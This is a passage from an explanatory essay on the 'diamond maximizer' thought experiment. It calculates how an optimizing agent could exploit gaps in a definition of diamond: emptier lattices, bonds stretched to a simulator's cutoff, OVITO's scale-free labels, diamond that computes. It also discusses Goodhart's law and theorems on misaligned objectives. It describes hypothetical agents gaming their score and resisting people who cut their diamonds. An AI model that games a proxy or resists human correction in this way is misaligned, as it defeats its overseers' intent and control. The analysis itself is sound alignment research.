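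*Preparation of T-carbon by plasma enhanced chemical vapor deposition*, by a second group (Xu, Liu and colleagues), describes an attempt to grow T-carbon on diamond from a hot gas. According to Yi and colleagues, T-carbon made up 1.46% of the mixed sample by weight, and its repeating cube was 0.785 to 0.789 nanometres wide, again larger than predicted.

Part of the evidence is a pair of X-ray peaks at 39.41° and 61.34°. These peaks fit a larger crystal than the one Sheng and colleagues predicted, whose repeating cube is 0.752 nanometres wide. Bragg's law, which relates the angle of a peak to the spacing between planes of atoms, puts the predicted crystal's peaks from the same planes at 41.6° and 64.3°. Sheng and colleagues instead listed them at 39.72° and 61.35°, which are close to the measured angles but do not follow from their predicted crystal.

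Gang Su, a co-author of the 2011 prediction, also co-wrote the second synthesis paper and the 2022 review. Other researchers have accepted the results too. *T-Carbon Structure*, an entry by Eckert, Divilov and colleagues in a library of crystal structures, lists T-carbon as found experimentally, and the 2025 review by Zhang and colleagues counts it among the few predicted carbon crystals that chemists have made. The samples may well contain T-carbon, but a larger, purer sample would settle the matter, as it did for hexagonal diamond.

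### Emptier networks

The same replacement in hexagonal diamond gives L-carbon. Yi and colleagues list both T-carbon and L-carbon at 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre, so the two tie under the volume score, much as cubic and hexagonal diamond tied under the published definition.

Other predicted crystals are much lighter, but only some of their atoms count. Yne-diamond is diamond with a pair of carbon atoms inserted into every bond, and TY-carbon is T-carbon with a pair inserted into every bond between its tetrahedra. The inserted atoms have two neighbours each.

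| Network | Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | Volume compared with diamond | Share of atoms that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3.52 | 1 | all |
| FCC-C32 | 2.75 | 1.3 | all |
| T-carbon and L-carbon | 1.50 | 2.3 | all |
| Yne-diamond | 0.926 | 3.8 | one in five |
| TY-carbon | 0.523 | 6.7 | half |

If one uncounted atom disqualifies a crystal, TY-carbon and yne-diamond fail. A more lenient author might divide the volume equally among the atoms and add up the shares of the counted ones. TY-carbon would then score 3.4 times as much as diamond, well above T-carbon, while yne-diamond would score less than diamond. Longer chains between the tetrahedra would score higher still, because the volume grows faster than the number of uncounted atoms. Esser and colleagues find that TY-carbon has slightly less energy per atom than T-carbon, but calculations disagree about whether TY-carbon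 would hold together.

Even when every atom must count, there seems to be no emptiest network. Replacing each atom in diamond with a tetrahedron of four atoms gives T-carbon, a step chemists call augmentation. An agent could do the same to T-carbon, because each of its atoms also has four bonds, one for each corner of the new tetrahedron. The result would be another four-connected network, which could be augmented again.

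Suppose the bonds keep T-carbon's lengths, e = 0.1502 nanometres within a tetrahedron and b = 0.1417 between two. After n steps, a cluster of 4ⁿ atoms stands in for each atom of diamond. The cluster is itself roughly a tetrahedron, with edge Lₙ:

L₁ = e, and Lₙ = 2Lₙ₋₁ + b

The centres of neighbouring clusters are a distance Dₙ = √(3/2) Lₙ + b apart, and the volume per atom is 8Dₙ³/(3√3 × 4ⁿ).

| Augmentations | Atoms per cluster | Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | Volume compared with diamond |
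|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (T-carbon) | 4 | 1.50 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.65 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.15 | 24 |

Each further step roughly doubles the volume that a given amount of carbon fills, because the cluster takes up about eight times as much space but uses only four times as much carbon. In theory, the volume score has no maximum.

Chemistry probably sets a limit well before that. In the second step, most atoms have one bond pointing directly away from another. This arrangement is more lopsided than T-carbon's, so the crystal might collapse into something denser. Research on flat carbon offers a partial parallel. In *Structural, Electronic and Mechanical properties of all-sp2 graphene allotropes*, Morresi, Pedrielli and colleagues (2018) used augmentation to look for the lightest sheets in which every atom has three neighbours. They reached about half of graphene's density,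 but found that sheets below a certain density lose graphene's rigidity. A network without that rigidity would still satisfy the four-neighbour rule, so the loss would matter to the agent only if the network folded up and filled less space.

With larger gaps, it becomes less clear which empty space counts as part of a diamond. If a diamond's volume includes everything inside its outer surface, a hollow ball does better than any of these lattices. A gram of solid diamond fills 0.28 cubic centimetres. Spread into a shell 10 nanometres thick, the same gram would form a ball three metres across that encloses 14 cubic metres. Air pressure would crush the ball on Earth, but an agent could build it in space.

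Counting only the space that nothing else could occupy would exclude the inside of the bubble, but also part of T-carbon's volume. Qin, Hao and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring T-carbon for Energy Applications*, calculate that the gaps in T-carbon have room for one hydrogen molecule for every two carbon atoms, although the last molecules would have to be forced in.

### Pulling on real diamond

An agent limited to ordinary diamond could still gain some volume by stretching it. Large diamonds crack before they stretch much, because cracks start at flaws. Very thin ones can stretch much farther.

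In 2018 Amit Banerjee and colleagues used a probe to bend single-crystal diamond needles about 300 nanometres thick. The outer side of the curve stretched by up to 9%, and the needles then sprang back. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the needles' smooth surfaces and lack of defects. The following year, Anmin Nie and colleagues bent needles only 60 nanometres thick inside an electron microscope and reached a stretch of 13.4%.

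Bending hardly changes a needle's total volume, since the inner side of the curve shortens as the outer side lengthens. A 2021 experiment by Chaoqun Dang and colleagues is more relevant to the volume score. They cut bridges about a micrometre long and 100 nanometres wide from single crystals and pulled them lengthwise, reaching uniform strains of up to 9.7%.

Dang's team also calculated how strain of this size would affect diamond's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Pulling in the right direction could lower the gap from about 5 eV to as little as 3 eV. Measurements on a stretched sample showed the gap shrinking as expected. This interests engineers because a smaller gap could make diamond more useful in electronics. Neither the strain nor the smaller gap affects the score, because each atom keeps the same four neighbours.

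Diamond narrows slightly when pulled, so a 9.7% stretch along the edge of its repeating cube adds only about 7.5% to its volume, while switching to the T-carbon structure adds 134%.

A stretched lattice also needs something to keep pulling on it. In an object at rest with no outside forces on it, the internal pushes and pulls average out to zero, so a diamond frame holding a diamond bridge taut would shrink by about as much as the bridge grew. The agent would need a frame of some other material, which would score nothing.

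Stretching T-carbon could lower its score. In simulations that Yi and colleagues describe, pulling T-carbon wires in two of three directions broke bonds inside the tetrahedra. Up to 80% of the bonds became graphite-like.

### When a bond is only a distance

In all these cases, a bond has meant shared electrons. Calculating what the electrons do is slow for a large simulation, so researchers often treat two carbon atoms as bonded if they are within a fixed distance of each other. Liang and colleagues used 0.18 nanometres for their nanodiamonds, and 0.185 is a common choice for disordered carbon. Yi and colleagues describe a simulation of T-carbon that used 0.2. *A 2D T-carbon 2-(111) structure with tunable electric and optical properties* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2024) treats atoms more than 0.22 nanometres apart as no longer bonded.

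In ordinary diamond, all these cutoffs give each atom exactly four neighbours, because they fall between the distances to the nearest atoms (0.154 nanometres) and the next nearest (0.252 nanometres).

The choice matters when the score is volume, because an agent can enlarge the crystal until its bonds are as long as the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.185 nanometres, diamond can grow by a factor of 0.185/0.1544 = 1.198, or about 20%, in every direction, which multiplies its volume by 1.198³, or about 1.72. Every atom would still have four others within the cutoff, so a program using this shortcut would report a perfect four-connected network. The agent could do the same to T-carbon by lengthening both kinds of bond to the cutoff.

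| Cutoff (nm) | Largest uniform stretch of diamond | Volume of stretched diamond | Volume of stretched T-carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 17% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.185 | 20% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.20 | 29% | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.22 | 42% | 2.9 | 8.0 |

The volumes are multiples of the volume that the same carbon fills as unstretched diamond.

A real diamond would break before stretching by 20% in every direction. The Birch–Murnaghan formula from the previous section gives a rough limit. As the crystal expands, its resistance rises to a maximum of 80 to 90 GPa at a stretch of 18 to 20%, depending on the constants used. Beyond that, the resistance falls and nothing stops the crystal from tearing apart. The estimate assumes a flawless crystal at absolute zero, so a real one would fail earlier. Even if the stretched crystal held, it would have about 1.6 eV per atom more energy than ordinary diamond. That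 is more energy than T-carbon has, and the stretched crystal would also fill less space.

If T-carbon can exist, it has real covalent bonds and satisfies the four-neighbour rule as Yudkowsky wrote it. A more accurate calculation of its electrons would confirm that its atoms count, so the rule itself is incomplete. Overstretched diamond, by contrast, satisfies only the distance shortcut. Calculating its electrons properly or trying to build the crystal would expose the mistake, as with other results of searches that exploit a simulator's errors.

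### Software that recognizes diamond

Some programs check the pattern of atoms as well as the distances between them. OVITO, which researchers use to display and analyse simulated materials, has a routine that labels atoms as cubic or hexagonal diamond. For each atom, it finds the four nearest neighbours, then each neighbour's three other nearest neighbours. It labels the central atom as diamond if these twelve second neighbours are arranged as in either crystal.

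T-carbon fails this test. Three of each atom's four neighbours are also bonded to one another, so each atom has only six atoms two bonds away, instead of the twelve in diamond.

The routine has no fixed cutoff distance. It sets each atom's distance scale from the average distance to the twelve neighbors, so it can recognize the same pattern in silicon, germanium or diamond under pressure. A uniform stretch changes every distance by the same factor, so the label stays the same whether the crystal grows by 20% or a thousandfold. The routine was built to classify solids, where atoms are never that far apart and the flexible scale is an advantage.

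An agent scored on the volume that this routine labels as diamond would move its carbon atoms as far apart as possible while keeping them in the same pattern. Unlike the overstretched crystal, this arrangement might be physically possible. Physicists already use laser light to hold atoms of other elements in regular patterns, hundreds of nanometres apart. With 500 nanometres between neighbours, none of the carbon atoms would be bonded to anything, and a gram of carbon would fill about 9,600 cubic metres, nearly four Olympic swimming pools.

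## Diamond that also computes

Because the published definition covers only what diamond is made of, a diamond that runs a computer program scores as much as one that does nothing, provided its atoms keep their four carbon neighbours. An agent trying to make as much diamond as possible needs computers to find carbon, control its machines and check for damage, so it would gain by building those computers out of diamond.

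Yudkowsky's agent starts with a very large physical computer. The matter in that computer could have become diamond, and it adds nothing to the agent's score while it stays in another form. No published discussion of the diamond maximizer seems to cover a computer that itself counts as diamond, so the argument here comes from the definition. Figures for losses and capacities are new calculations unless a source is named.

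### Computronium and the price of a bit

Computronium is matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. The idea goes back to the physicist Norman Margolus and the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli. Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, credits them with coining the related term "programmable matter" in 1991. They used it for CAM-8, a machine they designed to run cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update based on the state of nearby cells. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, describes the original concept as many small computing elements spread through space, each communicating only with its nearest neighbours.

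Margolus later predicted that the most powerful computers would be "macroscopic crystalline arrays of identical invertible computing elements". An invertible element's inputs can be worked out from its outputs. Leitl (1998) posted the passage containing this prediction to a mailing list after a reader asked where the word "computronium" came from.

A reversible computer, built from invertible elements, erases no information and so avoids a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin and a hundred times less at 3 kelvin.

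Even at room temperature, erasing a bit at the Landauer limit takes little energy compared with adding a carbon atom to diamond. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, estimated that a machine building diamond atom by atom would use about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom, assuming that the energy of each new bond escapes as heat. That is enough energy for about 390 erasures at the limit.

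### What a defect costs

Pure diamond is a poor material for a computer. It doesn't conduct electricity and has almost no magnetism, according to Science News' *Quantum Cocoon*, which quotes the physicist David Awschalom on the role of impurities: "It's the dirt that gives rise to the unusual properties." The published definition penalizes most kinds of impurity.

A single foreign atom in the lattice removes five atoms from the count, one at its own site and the four carbons around it, which each lose a carbon neighbour. An empty site also removes five. A nitrogen-vacancy centre, the colour centre made of a nitrogen atom beside an empty site, removes eight, from the two sites and the six carbons next to them. The related centres with silicon, germanium or tin, in which the foreign atom sits midway between two empty sites, also remove eight.

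| Feature | Counted atoms lost | What can change without moving an atom |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-13 in place of carbon-12 | 0 | Direction of the nuclear spin |
| Boron or nitrogen atom in a carbon site | 5 | Electric charge |
| Empty site | 5 | Electric charge |
| Nitrogen-vacancy centre | 8 | Electric charge, electron spin |
| Silicon, germanium or tin centre | 8 | Electric charge, electron spin |

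These figures compare a flawed crystal with a perfect one of the same size. An agent with a fixed stock of carbon could put the displaced atoms in another diamond, which would reduce the loss to four for a foreign atom and six for a nitrogen-vacancy centre. A carbon-13 atom causes no loss in either case, since Yudkowsky allows a carbon nucleus any number of neutrons.

### Writing in isotopes

An agent could therefore store data in its diamonds by choosing which isotope goes where. If carbon-12 stands for 0 and carbon-13 for 1, each atom holds one bit. Random data needs equal numbers of the two, so the average atom weighs about 12.5 atomic mass units and a gram holds 4.8 × 10²² bits.

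The science fiction writer Charles Stross described a version of this, called "memory diamond", in a 2007 talk, *Shaping the future*. His scheme uses two atoms per bit, which gives about 2.4 × 10²² bits per gram. Carbon-12 followed by carbon-13 means zero, and the reverse order means one. The "data diamond" in *Information Storage*, from the collaborative science fiction project Orion's Arm, works on the same principle.

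Only 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, though Stross assumed that the two isotopes are about equally common. An agent that wanted equal amounts would have to make more carbon-13. A carbon-13 atom is 8% heavier than a carbon-12 atom, so a diamond filled with random data uses about 4% more mass per atom than pure carbon-12. If the agent makes its carbon from other elements, it ends up with one fewer counted atom for every 24 bits because of the extra neutrons.

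It can also use the natural mixture as it is. When a fraction p of the atoms are carbon-13, the most information that their arrangement can hold, in bits per atom, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.011 this gives 0.087 bits per atom, or 4.4 × 10²¹ bits per gram. The agent needs no new isotopes and loses no counted atoms. It only has to choose where each carbon-13 atom goes, which it could do while assembling the crystal. Stross's pairs would store about an eighth as much in natural carbon, because they need a carbon-13 atom for every bit.

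The same method would work for many other products. Iron has four stable isotopes, so a paperclip maximizer could write data into steel paperclips unless its definition of a paperclip mentioned isotopes.

Storing the data as empty sites would leave far less diamond. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) calculates that diamond could hold up to about 176 bits per cubic nanometre, also one bit per site, if each lattice site were either full or empty. The diamond might have to be kept very cold. With random data, half the sites would be empty, and only one carbon atom in sixteen would have all four neighbours.

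### Storage that researchers have built

Existing diamond memories store data in defects that glow under a laser. Nobody has written data into diamond one isotope at a time. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Terabit-scale high-fidelity diamond data storage*, fired single laser pulses into a diamond to knock carbon atoms out of their sites. They varied the pulse energy to produce eight levels of brightness, so each spot held three bits. They reached 14.8 trillion bits per cubic centimetre, stored a Matisse picture of a cat, and read it back with 99.48% accuracy. They estimate the spots would last 10¹⁴ years at room temperature.

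The spots are less than 69 nanometres wide. Even if each were a ball of that width containing no counted atoms, the diamond would lose less than 0.1% of its score. But a gram of natural carbon with its isotopes in a chosen order could hold about a billion times as much data without losing any score.

Ali, Huang and Karki (2025), in *ND1 centers in diamond for long-term data storage in extreme conditions*, used a different defect, which the same laser can write and read. Its glow fades within two nanoseconds, which allows reading at up to 500 million bits per second. The glow survived strong acids, temperatures from 4 to 500 kelvin, and a year of repeated measurements. A typical pit on the surface was 90 nanometres deep and 400 to 500 nanometres wide. If the pit is roughly bowl-shaped, storing one bit displaces 1.7 billion atoms.

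Both methods make permanent marks. In *Reversible optical data storage below the diffraction limit*, Monge, Delord and Meriles (2024) instead changed the charge of existing nitrogen-vacancy centres. An extra electron changes how a centre responds to light, and the right laser can add or remove it. Strain in the crystal makes different centres respond to slightly different colours, which let the team write 12 different patterns into the same layer of a very cold diamond. New Atlas gives the density as 25 gigabytes per square inch.

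Rewriting this memory moves no atoms, so the score doesn't change. The diamond had about 30 nitrogen-vacancy centres per billion atoms. Each centre removed eight atoms from the count, so together they lowered the score by 2.4 parts in ten million.

### From memory to computing

A pattern of isotopes can store a program but cannot run it. Computing requires the state of one part to change depending on the state of another, and a carbon-13 atom in a crystal remains carbon-13 whatever surrounds it. The agent could change a bit by swapping two neighbouring atoms, but it would have to break seven bonds. At 3.7 electronvolts per bond, this would take about 1,400 times the energy of erasing a bit at room temperature, although a good machine might recover some of it. Eight atoms, the swapped pair and their six other neighbours, would also stop counting as diamond until the bonds re-formed.

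Nuclear spin offers a better way to compute. Some nuclei behave like tiny magnets that can point in different directions. Carbon-12 has no spin (Pountain 2012, *Idealog 160*), but carbon-13 does, and its spin can turn without disturbing any of its bonds. A carbon-13 atom can therefore take part in a calculation while still counting as diamond.

Physicists can control nuclear spins in diamond through a nearby colour centre. In *High-fidelity two-qubit gates in a 7-qubit register for quantum networks*, van Riggelen, Yun and colleagues (2026) controlled seven quantum bits (qubits) at one nitrogen-vacancy centre: the spins of its electron, its nitrogen nucleus and five carbon-13 nuclei. Radio pulses turn a nucleus one way or the other depending on the electron's state, which makes the operation a logic gate. The gates between the electron and each nucleus had an average fidelity of 99.18%, and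 the best reached 99.61%. Simulations suggest that networks of such registers could correct their own errors at gate fidelities of about 99.4% or higher. The team tested the register by calculating the lowest energies of two small molecules.

The seven qubits cost eight counted atoms, all of them because of the colour centre. The five carbon-13 nuclei cost nothing.

Work on other colour centres is also progressing. *High-Fidelity Single-Shot Readout and Selective Nuclear Spin Control* (2025) reports reading a germanium centre with 95.80% fidelity in a diamond cooled to within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero. *High-fidelity control of a 13C nuclear spin coupled to a tin-vacancy center* (2025) reports setting the combined state of a tin centre and one carbon-13 nucleus with 99.74% fidelity.

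An agent would have trouble packing isotope memory and spin registers together, because stray carbon-13 nuclei disturb the qubits. Van Riggelen and colleagues had to tune each gate to avoid turning other nuclei. They cite an earlier gate with 99.93% fidelity in a diamond with most of its carbon-13 removed, though that system had only two qubits. The agent would probably keep its registers in nearly pure carbon-12 and its isotope memory elsewhere.

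These registers are also slow and need a lot of other equipment. One of the gates takes roughly half a millisecond or longer, and the lasers and microwave sources around the diamond contain far more atoms than the register does. To account for this fairly, the agent would have to include whatever controls the spins. Some of that equipment could also be diamond, because diamond with about two boron atoms per thousand carbons conducts electricity like a poor metal and loses only about 1% of its counted atoms.

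### Transistors and moving parts

Ordinary computing needs switches. *Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (Merkle, Freitas and Allis, 2025) describes a design for one made only of carbon and hydrogen. Current flows through a thin thread of hexagonal diamond between two carbon nanotubes. A thicker sleeve of hexagonal diamond insulates the thread, and a wider nanotube wraps around the sleeve. Applying a little over one volt between the wider tube and the thread turns the current on.

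The transistor has 7,694 atoms, of which 5,418 are in the sleeve, 1,774 in the outer tube, and 502 in the thread and its leads. The nanotubes score nothing, because their carbons have only three neighbours. Even if every atom in the sleeve counted, the transistor would score only 70% of the maximum, and the real figure is lower because hydrogen covers the sleeve's surfaces. The designers also suggest drilling holes in the sleeve to make the switch faster, which would lower the score further.

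However, the transistors could be a small part of a large diamond. Merkle and colleagues allow 1,000 cubic nanometres for each transistor and its wiring, and the transistor itself fills less than 5% of that. A cubic centimetre would contain 10¹⁸ transistors. At full speed, that cubic centimetre would give off 10 trillion watts, as much energy every six seconds as the Hiroshima bomb. Running a million times slower, it could perform 10²⁵ switching operations per second on 10 watts. Each operation would then use less energy than the Landauer limit, so the computer would have to be reversible.

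Older designs compute with moving parts. In the engineer Eric Drexler's rod logic, a sliding rod with a knob crosses another rod at right angles, and the knob's position determines whether the second rod can move. Enough of these crossings can carry out any logical operation. Nobody has built Drexler's standard design, but according to Freitas it would have a million such gates in a cube about 400 nanometres wide, perform a billion operations per second and use 60 billionths of a watt.

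Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, replaced the sliding rods with stiff bars that pivot. Two linked frames form a lock, in which moving one frame prevents the other from moving. At 100 million cycles per second, friction in a joint would waste about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per operation. A lock has several joints and would waste about ten times as much, which is still about 100,000 times below the Landauer limit. A mechanical computer also loses any energy it puts into moving its parts and can't recover. *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022) points out that recovery would be incomplete because real gates are neither perfectly rigid nor perfectly elastic. One remedy it gives is to use molecular gates whose kinetic energy is not much greater than that of thermal motion.

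Moving parts need gaps between them, and every gap has two surfaces. The part of a gate that Merkle and colleagues modelled has 87,595 carbon atoms and 33,100 hydrogens. If each hydrogen is bonded to a different carbon, 38% of the carbons score nothing, even if all the others have four carbon neighbours. By the surface count used earlier for a cube, a fraction a/w of the atoms in a long square rod of width w score nothing, where a is the 0.357-nanometre width of diamond's repeating cube. That fraction is 36% for Drexler's one-nanometre rods and 0.36% for rods 100 nanometres wide.

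The agent could therefore accept slower computation in exchange for a higher score. Engineers want small parts because they are fast, but an agent with billions of years could use thick, slow ones. This kind of friction also decreases as the machine slows down, so a slower machine does more computing per joule.

### Hardware against product

Most maximizers have to choose between making more machines and making more product. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. A factory isn't a paperclip, so the agent eventually has to take its factories apart. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, by contrast, describes an agent with a purely mathematical goal, which turns all available mass into computronium and has no physical product to make.

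A diamond maximizer could use the same atoms as both diamond and computing hardware. If a fraction h of its carbon is in machines, and a fraction λ of the machines' atoms don't count as diamond, the machines lower its score by a fraction hλ. λ is 1 for an ordinary computer but can be much less for hardware made of diamond.

| Hardware | Share of atoms not counted (λ) | Average time lost per atom in a billion years |
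|---|---|---|
| Silicon chips | 1 | 1 billion years |
| Links and rotary joints | about 0.38 | 380 million years |
| Boron-doped wiring | about 0.01 | 10 million years |
| Rods 100 nanometres wide | 0.0036 | 3.6 million years |
| Nitrogen-vacancy centres, 30 per billion atoms | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 240 years |
| Isotope memory in natural carbon | 0 | none |

The row for nitrogen-vacancy centres leaves out the equipment that controls them, so a working computer would lose more.

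The difference affects when the agent should dismantle the machines that guard its diamond. Suppose scoring ends at a known date, perhaps because protons decay, and unguarded diamond disappears at a rate r per year. Dismantling the machines with T years left gains hλT, because their atoms start to count, but loses about rT²/2, because the rest of the diamond is no longer protected. The agent should therefore dismantle them when T falls below 2hλ/r.

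If guards use 1% of the carbon and the diamond would last a billion years on average without them, guards made of ordinary materials should be dismantled 20 million years before the end. Guards with a λ as low as that of the nitrogen-vacancy diamond should stay until the last five years. An ordinary maximizer also has to leave its last machine standing, since nothing remains to take it apart, but this wastes very little if the machine is diamond.

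The published definition favours asteroid-sized diamonds, which would have plenty of room for computation. Each could hold about 7 × 10⁴¹ bits in the arrangement of its natural isotopes. It could also contain 2 × 10²⁸ nitrogen-vacancy centres before they lowered its score by as much as its surface and its own gravity already do.

Energy is the remaining limit on computing, but the agent has more than enough while it is still making carbon from hydrogen. Twelve hydrogen atoms weigh 0.8% more than the carbon-12 atom they can become, a difference equivalent to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. If the agent captured all of it, making one carbon atom would supply enough energy to erase nearly five billion bits at room temperature. Once the hydrogen is gone, further fusion would use up carbon, so computing would compete with diamond again.

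Slow, reversible computing in the cold would make the remaining energy last much longer, so the agent could repair its diamonds for longer and put off any need for the giant planets or dust described earlier. The energy would still run out eventually, because correcting errors erases information, which uses energy.

### Whether anything has gone wrong

The definition allows any number of neutrons, so a diamond can store data in its arrangement of isotopes without losing score. The definition also has no clause about function, so it doesn't exclude the other computing structures. Yudkowsky's test is whether people would naturally call the top-scoring structure diamond. A diamond with its carbon-13 atoms in a chosen order passes easily, because every natural diamond contains carbon-13 in some order. A few colour centres shouldn't matter either. According to Physics Today's *Diamond could serve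 as quantum memory storage* (2011), nitrogen is one of diamond's most common impurities and turns stones yellow. Jewellers still sell these stones as diamonds.

A computing diamond can be as hard, clear and cubic as any other, so in that sense the definition has worked. Neopentane and the stretched lattices scored well while lacking most of diamond's defining properties. The computing diamond breaks only the assumption that the diamond would be passive.

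Someone who wanted the diamonds for jewellery might still object, because a diamond that could detect a saw and signal for help would be hard to cut. The agent has a reason to resist, since cutting loses counted atoms. However, a maximizer with steel guards would resist for the same reason, and would dismantle the guards only near the end of its plans. Building the guards into the diamond serves the same purpose with fewer resources.

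A more serious objection is that the diamond might contain minds. Orion's Arm's *Computronium* counts brain tissue as computronium and says each person has about 1.5 kilograms of it. Whether a diamond computer could be conscious is an open question, but if it could, an agent that simulated people to predict their behaviour might create minds inside its diamonds. The definition gives a crystal that stores an inventory the same score as one that contains a mind in pain, provided both have the same number of qualifying atoms. Only a clause requiring inert diamond would distinguish them. Without that clause, the agent would run whichever computation best protected its carbon.

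## Why the maxima lie at extremes

Each counting rule leaves some feature of the structure unspecified. In most of the cases so far, the highest-scoring structure takes that feature as far as physics or the four-neighbour rule allows.

| Counting rule | Winning structure | Feature left open | Where it ends up | Still diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted atoms, over time | Cubic diamond spheres 23 kilometres in radius | Size of each body | In between | Yes |
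| Counted atoms, over time | Diamond that stores data and computes | Order of the isotopes | Whatever helps the agent | Yes |
| Separate diamonds | Neopentane | Carbon atoms per piece | Lowest possible, five | No |
| Atoms per unit volume | tI12, or BC8 under extreme pressure | Room between atoms that are not bonded | Lowest that four neighbours allow | Doubtful |
| Volume filled | T-carbon, then emptier networks | Empty space in the lattice | As high as the lattice can bear | No |
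| Volume, with bonds judged by distance | Overstretched diamond | Bond length | The cutoff | No |
| Volume that OVITO labels as diamond | Carbon atoms held far apart | Distance between atoms | No upper limit | No |

In the two rows that end in real diamond, the open feature doesn't go to either end of its range, partly by luck. Without gravity, the best diamond would be as large as the carbon supply allowed, but it would still be diamond. An extreme result is bad only if people care about the feature at the extreme.

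### One variable, two opposite ends

In a simple model, different rules can push the same feature to opposite extremes. Suppose an agent splits N carbon atoms into equal clusters of k atoms. The figures here are new calculations based on the surface losses worked out earlier.

If the agent scores one point per cluster, its score is:

S₁ = N/k

If it scores one point per counted atom, the surface matters. A cluster's volume grows in proportion to k, but its surface grows only in proportion to k^(2/3), so the share of atoms at the surface falls as the cluster grows:

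S₂ ≈ N(1 − c/k^(1/3))

For a diamond sphere, c is about 2.8. This follows from the earlier loss of 0.31 nm/R, because a sphere of k atoms has a radius R of about 0.111 nm × k^(1/3). The formula is unreliable for clusters of a few dozen atoms, so the first row below uses the exact figures for neopentane. N is 10²², roughly the number of atoms in a one-carat stone.

| Atoms per cluster | Clusters | Counted atoms |
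|---|---|---|
| 5 (neopentane) | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 9.97 × 10²¹ |
| 10²² (one piece) | 1 | just under 1.0 × 10²² |

The slope of the first score is −N/k², which is negative for every k, so the score is highest when clusters have five atoms, the fewest the four-neighbour rule permits. The slope of the second is cN/(3k^(4/3)), which is always positive, so that score is highest when a single cluster contains all N atoms.

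The score that counts clusters favours its extreme more strongly than the score that counts atoms. Halving k always doubles the number of clusters, but merging clusters of a billion atoms into a single piece adds less than 0.3% to the number of counted atoms, so even a tiny penalty on size can stop the clusters from growing that far.

Under the published definition, growth reduces the loss at the surface but increases the loss to gravity, so the best size is in between, at the 23-kilometre radius worked out earlier.

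Gravity is no reason for an agent that counts clusters to make them larger. A shortage of hydrogen is not a reason either, at least among the diamondoids and neopentane, because smaller clusters need less hydrogen each, even though they need more per carbon atom.

Yudkowsky distinguishes this tendency from ordinary ambiguity. "As many diamonds as possible" could refer to gemstones, dust or molecules. An agent that picked one of these meanings at random might well make gemstones, but a maximizer would always pick molecules.

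### Russell's observation and a theorem

Yudkowsky's account of edge instantiation cites an observation about unconstrained features that Stuart Russell made in a short online comment, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. He compares this to the stories of the genie and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

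Variables that aren't part of the score often go to extremes, but not always. Cluster size does because changing it raises the score. The order of isotopes in a crystal doesn't affect the score, so the agent can choose whatever order is convenient.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. The person gives a robot a goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

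"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if a robot's optimization process settles, every attribute missing from its goal ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the goal. Its score would rise, so the process could not have settled there.

Counting clusters is a case of this with two attributes, the number of clusters and the size of each, whose product can't exceed N. The goal rewards only the number, so the size falls to five.

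The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. The first is that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded), so moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough. Both conditions hold, for example, if each attribute can fall without limit, its benefits and resource use add to those of the others, its resource use never becomes negligible, and its extra benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero.

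Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the system's goal includes only two of them. Whichever two the designer picks, total value rises at first but eventually falls below where it started.

The theorems cover only some of the diamond cases. They assume that every attribute uses up resources, but under the published definition larger pieces contain more counted atoms, so size goes up instead of down. The second theorem also requires that the outcome can be very bad. For someone who cares only about diamond, the worst outcome of the cluster count is a world without diamond. The outcome could be much worse for someone who also cares about the living things whose carbon the agent would use.

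An agent can have reason to take extreme measures even when its target is an ordinary amount instead of a maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines an agent that must keep the number of widgets, w, at 15 and has utility −(w − 15)². Its expected utility is −var(w) − (E(w) − 15)², where E(w) is the average of w and var(w) is its variance, a measure of how much w fluctuates. The agent can bring the average to 15 by ordinary work, but it then gains by pushing the variance towards zero. An agent told to keep exactly fifteen diamonds would have a similar reason to take extreme precautions against theft.

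### When a proxy stops working

Later theorists have mostly asked when a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, stops being useful. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after an observation Charles Goodhart made in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one mechanism, called extremal Goodhart, that fits the diamond cases well. Under weak optimization, the proxy may show no sign of failing. Among gemstones, for example, having more stones usually means having more diamond. But strong optimization leads to situations unlike any in which people checked the proxy.

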